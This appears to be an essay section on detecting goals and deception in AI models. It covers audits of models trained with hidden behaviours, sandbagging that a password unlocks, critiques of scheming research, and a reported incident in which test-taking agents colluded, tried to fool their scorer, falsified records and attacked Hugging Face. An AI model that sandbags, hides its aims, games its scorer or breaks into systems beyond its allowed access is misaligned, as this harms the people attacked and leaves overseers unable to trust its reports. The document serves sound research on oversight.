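Finally, we could train a detector on simple cases of deception and hope that it works on strategic ones. It might, but we couldn't show that it did, as we would need to before doing anything as serious as pausing a deployment. The detector would also work only if different cases of deception had something in common inside the model. They may not, just as the chess program in Dennett's example stored nothing that represented its habit of bringing its queen out early.

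### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Another remedy, and the one researchers have taken furthest, is to create the missing examples. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, then ask someone to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams examined it without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective. Their success may not be due to transparency tools, because at least two of the methods in that study don't require access to a model's internals. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other makes it continue a piece of plain text. A model that has learned to hide something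 when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

Sheshadri and colleagues have since made a much larger collection. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, to show the behaviour but not admit to it. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests and trying to make users emotionally attached. An AI agent did the auditing so that the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could make ten guesses about each model, succeeding if one was right.

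Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models that had been trained more effectively not to confess.

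One of the easier models was sceptical about laws to regulate AI. The agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits by conversation, in 8 when it could see which features were active in the model, and in 14 when it had a tool that describes activations in words. But it found the behaviour in 15 audits with each of two tools that worked from outside the model.

Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence, but the agent didn't know how to use it. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its answers. A tool showed that features related to competitive programming were active, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

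Skilled people or a more capable agent might have done better with the same tools. Still, these results count against assuming that a tool that reads activations must be better than a good set of questions.

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included models that weren't sandbagging, because an audit in which every model is concealing an ability can't measure how often auditors would wrongly flag one that isn't. The sandbagging models did better when given a password, which proved that they had the ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who had access only to the outputs couldn't identify these models, so questioning a model from outside also has limits.

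### Does planting a behaviour plant a goal?

Even if an auditor finds exactly what the researchers planted, it may not be an objective in the mechanist's sense. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models in two ways. Some learned to imitate 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the planted behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way, and the researchers then told them that they were PRISM-4.

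Neither kind of training requires a model to run a search. A model that tries to make users attached to it might, like System A, compare possible replies by how attached they would make the user. But it could do just as well in training by learning to put warm remarks and personal questions where the example conversations had them, much like System B. A model that had learned from the documents might be playing a character it had read about. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, hardly seem to be aims at all.

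Smith and colleagues similarly say that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and not what it believes, so a model that needs a password to do well is probably following a reflex. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also describes its models' behaviour as an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. Training on invented documents can change what a model believes, but it sometimes fails, especially if the new belief is implausible. Researchers therefore have to check whether it worked, which is harder if they have also trained the model to hide the belief.

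The labels are more useful on the interpretive view. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed it more than the original model did. On that view, if "it wants users to become attached" predicts what a model writes across a wide range of scenarios, the model has that goal, whatever the training did to its internals.

On the counterfactual view, we would also need to tell the model that a user is already as attached to it as she could be, and see whether it stops trying to win her over. If researchers ran such tests on planted models and kept the ones that passed, they would have better examples for testing a detector of deliberate optimisation.

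Audits can still show that a tool is weak. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, so a behaviour planted this way may be easier to find than one that arose gradually. If a tool misses the planted behaviour, we have little reason to expect it to find one that developed without anyone intending it.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

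Some researchers think that people are too quick to attribute goals to AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI *scheming*, or pursuing unwanted goals covertly and strategically, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to talk to a chimpanzee called Nim, later recorded and counted all of Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim may just have made signs for things he liked until somebody gave him one.

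Summerfield and colleagues say that research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes and often lacks control conditions or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down will sometimes carry on with the problems. As a control, a researcher could tell it to recommend one dessert and mention that a second is better. If it sometimes recommended the second dessert, nobody would think it was resisting human control.

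Summerfield and colleagues also object to mentalistic language that goes beyond the evidence. One paper claimed that language models often know when researchers are evaluating them, because the models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use. But a network that can distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They regard the intentional stance as a source of bias, since people readily adopt it towards anything that behaves a little like a person.

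Someone who holds the interpretive view can accept most of this, because one dramatic story doesn't show that a goal predicts a system's behaviour well. If the system behaves quite differently when researchers change the story, the goal was a poor description of its behaviour.

The paper also answers some objections. One is that a single example is enough to show that something dangerous can happen. The paper replies that if a tennis player once calls a good serve out, we can't tell whether it was cheating or a mistake until we see whether it keeps happening. Another objection is that scheming would be so harmful that we should treat any kind of data as evidence of it. The paper answers that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence. That seems right, but the importance of the outcome should affect what we do. A designer might reasonably hold back a system that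 has a one in ten chance of scheming, without believing that it is scheming.

Avoiding mentalistic language altogether would be difficult. Smith and colleagues point out that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone, so we need to talk about beliefs even to explain what a deception detector is for. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such language can be part of a reasonable description, but they want researchers to justify it, for instance by showing that a system that gives false information also maintains an accurate representation of the truth. Transparency tools could help show this.

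### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the studies they criticise used invented scenarios. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI actually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took part in an investigation at OpenAI's offices over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how their test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

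The agents were taking a hacking test. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a *flag*, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved this way. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The best evidence about their motive is that, within hours of starting to exchange messages, they could already generate the flag (the answer) for any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check. They spent much of the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of this work.

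The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it replace its task with an easier one. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

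This evidence has serious gaps. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to analyse them. These analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, although METR found only small tests of this. Around 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

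On the interpretive view, the case for the motive is fairly strong. "They want to know how the scorer works so that they can fool it" explains two things that "they want the answers" does not: why the agents kept going once they could produce the flags, and why many wanted to falsify their own records. But one motive may not fit all 700 agents. METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. "It wants to help the group" may predict those agents' behaviour better. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join in.

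On the counterfactual view, it matters particularly that the agents already had the flags. They attacked Hugging Face anyway, so getting the answers was not their reason. We could test the motive that METR proposes by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed environment and convincing the agents that nobody would check how they got their flags. If they submitted the flags without trying to attack, we would conclude that they had wanted to understand the scorer in order to pass. OpenAI says it has deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it, so for now nobody can easily try this on the model that matters most.

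A mechanist would ask whether the agents compared their options by a score. The agents' written reasoning suggests they sometimes did. One agent considered tampering with the scoring of its own task, estimated that this would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20 per cent, and decided against it. This looks like a search carried out in words. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine what it does. We could test this by changing the estimates and letting the agent continue from there. If it went ahead with the tampering after we changed the risk to 1 per cent, the estimate had probably affected its choice. We would still have to look inside the model to study choices it made without writing down its reasons.

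This is probably the most important attribution of a motive so far for an AI system's behaviour outside a contrived scenario. The investigators based it on what the agents wrote and did, not on their activations, so it didn't depend on transparency tools in the strict sense.

Even if OpenAI knew the motive, other questions would remain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

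### Finding something and finding nothing

Suppose the news site's engineers find that their recommender searches for ways to make readers predictable, and an activation intervention confirms it. On the mechanistic view, this shows that the recommender is deliberately optimising for predictability, provided that no equally good explanation of the network leaves out the search. One such search is enough to show this, but to rule it out the engineers would have to show that the recommender never runs one for any reader.

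Finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, unless the tool usually detects such behaviour when it exists. With the models that were hardest to audit, the agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time, averaged across the tools. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit with this success rate finds nothing. Even if such audits never report a hidden behaviour that isn't there, the probability that the model has none rises only to 56 per cent. For objectives that nobody planted, we don't know the success rate, because we have no labelled cases to calculate it from.

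Engineers can sometimes clear a system of a suspected aim by finding the reason for its choices. If they suspect that System C is searching for predictable readers, they might trace its choices to a score for clicks and find that the score stays the same when they alter the system's forecasts of readers' views. They would then have found a different reason for its choices, which is stronger evidence than failing to find the suspected search.

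A system that isn't deliberately optimising for something can still be dangerous. Systems B and C change people's views without searching for ways to do so. A chatbot that invents citations can mislead a doctor without aiming to mislead anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have had no goal of harming the company. Retraining may also change a system that engineers have cleared.

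The engineers' findings about a system's aims should affect how they try to control it. Smith and colleagues note that we can measure a chatbot's flattery from its behaviour and probably reduce it with ordinary training, without deciding whether the chatbot intends to deceive. The engineers could likewise measure how far System B or C moves readers' views, then change its training or restrict what it shows. These methods are less reliable against a system like A, which may find a way round them or behave well only while the engineers are measuring.

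### Verdicts on the three recommenders

In the table, the disputed claim is that the recommender deliberately optimises for readers with predictable views. The engineers don't know in advance how any of the three systems works, so the table includes findings they would never make, such as that System B contains a search process.

| System | View | What would confirm the claim | What would refute it | Could a transparency tool deliver this? |
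|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mechanistic | A search whose score rises with forecast predictability, and choices that follow when engineers raise a forecast | A full account of A's choices in which no such score plays a part | It could confirm the claim if engineers can recognise the forecasts. To refute it, they would need to understand nearly the whole network. |
| A | Interpretive | "It wants predictable readers" predicts A best, even after engineers block its usual methods | Another description, such as "it wants clicks", predicts A better where the two disagree | Only indirectly, by helping to predict what A would do in untested cases |
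| A | Counterfactual | A loses its preference for angry articles once it forecasts that readers will become predictable anyway | A keeps that preference despite the new forecasts | Largely. A probe can check the forecasts, and an intervention can overwrite them. |
| B | Mechanistic | The same kind of search as in A | An account that traces B's choices to reflexes, with no comparison of options | It could refute the claim in principle, but failing to find a search is not enough. |
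| B | Interpretive | The description keeps predicting B across many topics, formats and new readers | The description often fails, and a few reflexes predict B better | Partly. It could reveal how varied the reflexes are, but engineers must decide how much goal-like behaviour is enough. |
| B | Counterfactual | B's training produces no such reflexes when readers would become predictable anyway | Training produces the same reflexes in that case | No. This needs a second training run, and the result applies to B together with its training. B alone has no beliefs or values to test. |
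| C | Mechanistic | A search whose score depends on making readers predictable | A score for clicks that stays the same when engineers alter forecasts of readers' views | Yes, if engineers can find the score and show that it determines C's choices |
| C | Interpretive | C gives up clicks to make readers more predictable | C chooses the article most likely to get a click, even when it leaves views unchanged | It is hardly necessary. Engineers can test this by choosing the right readers. |
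| C | Counterfactual | C changes its choices when readers are certain to become predictable anyway | C makes the same choices, although it has detected that this is certain | Partly. Engineers need the experiment, but a probe can check what C has detected. |
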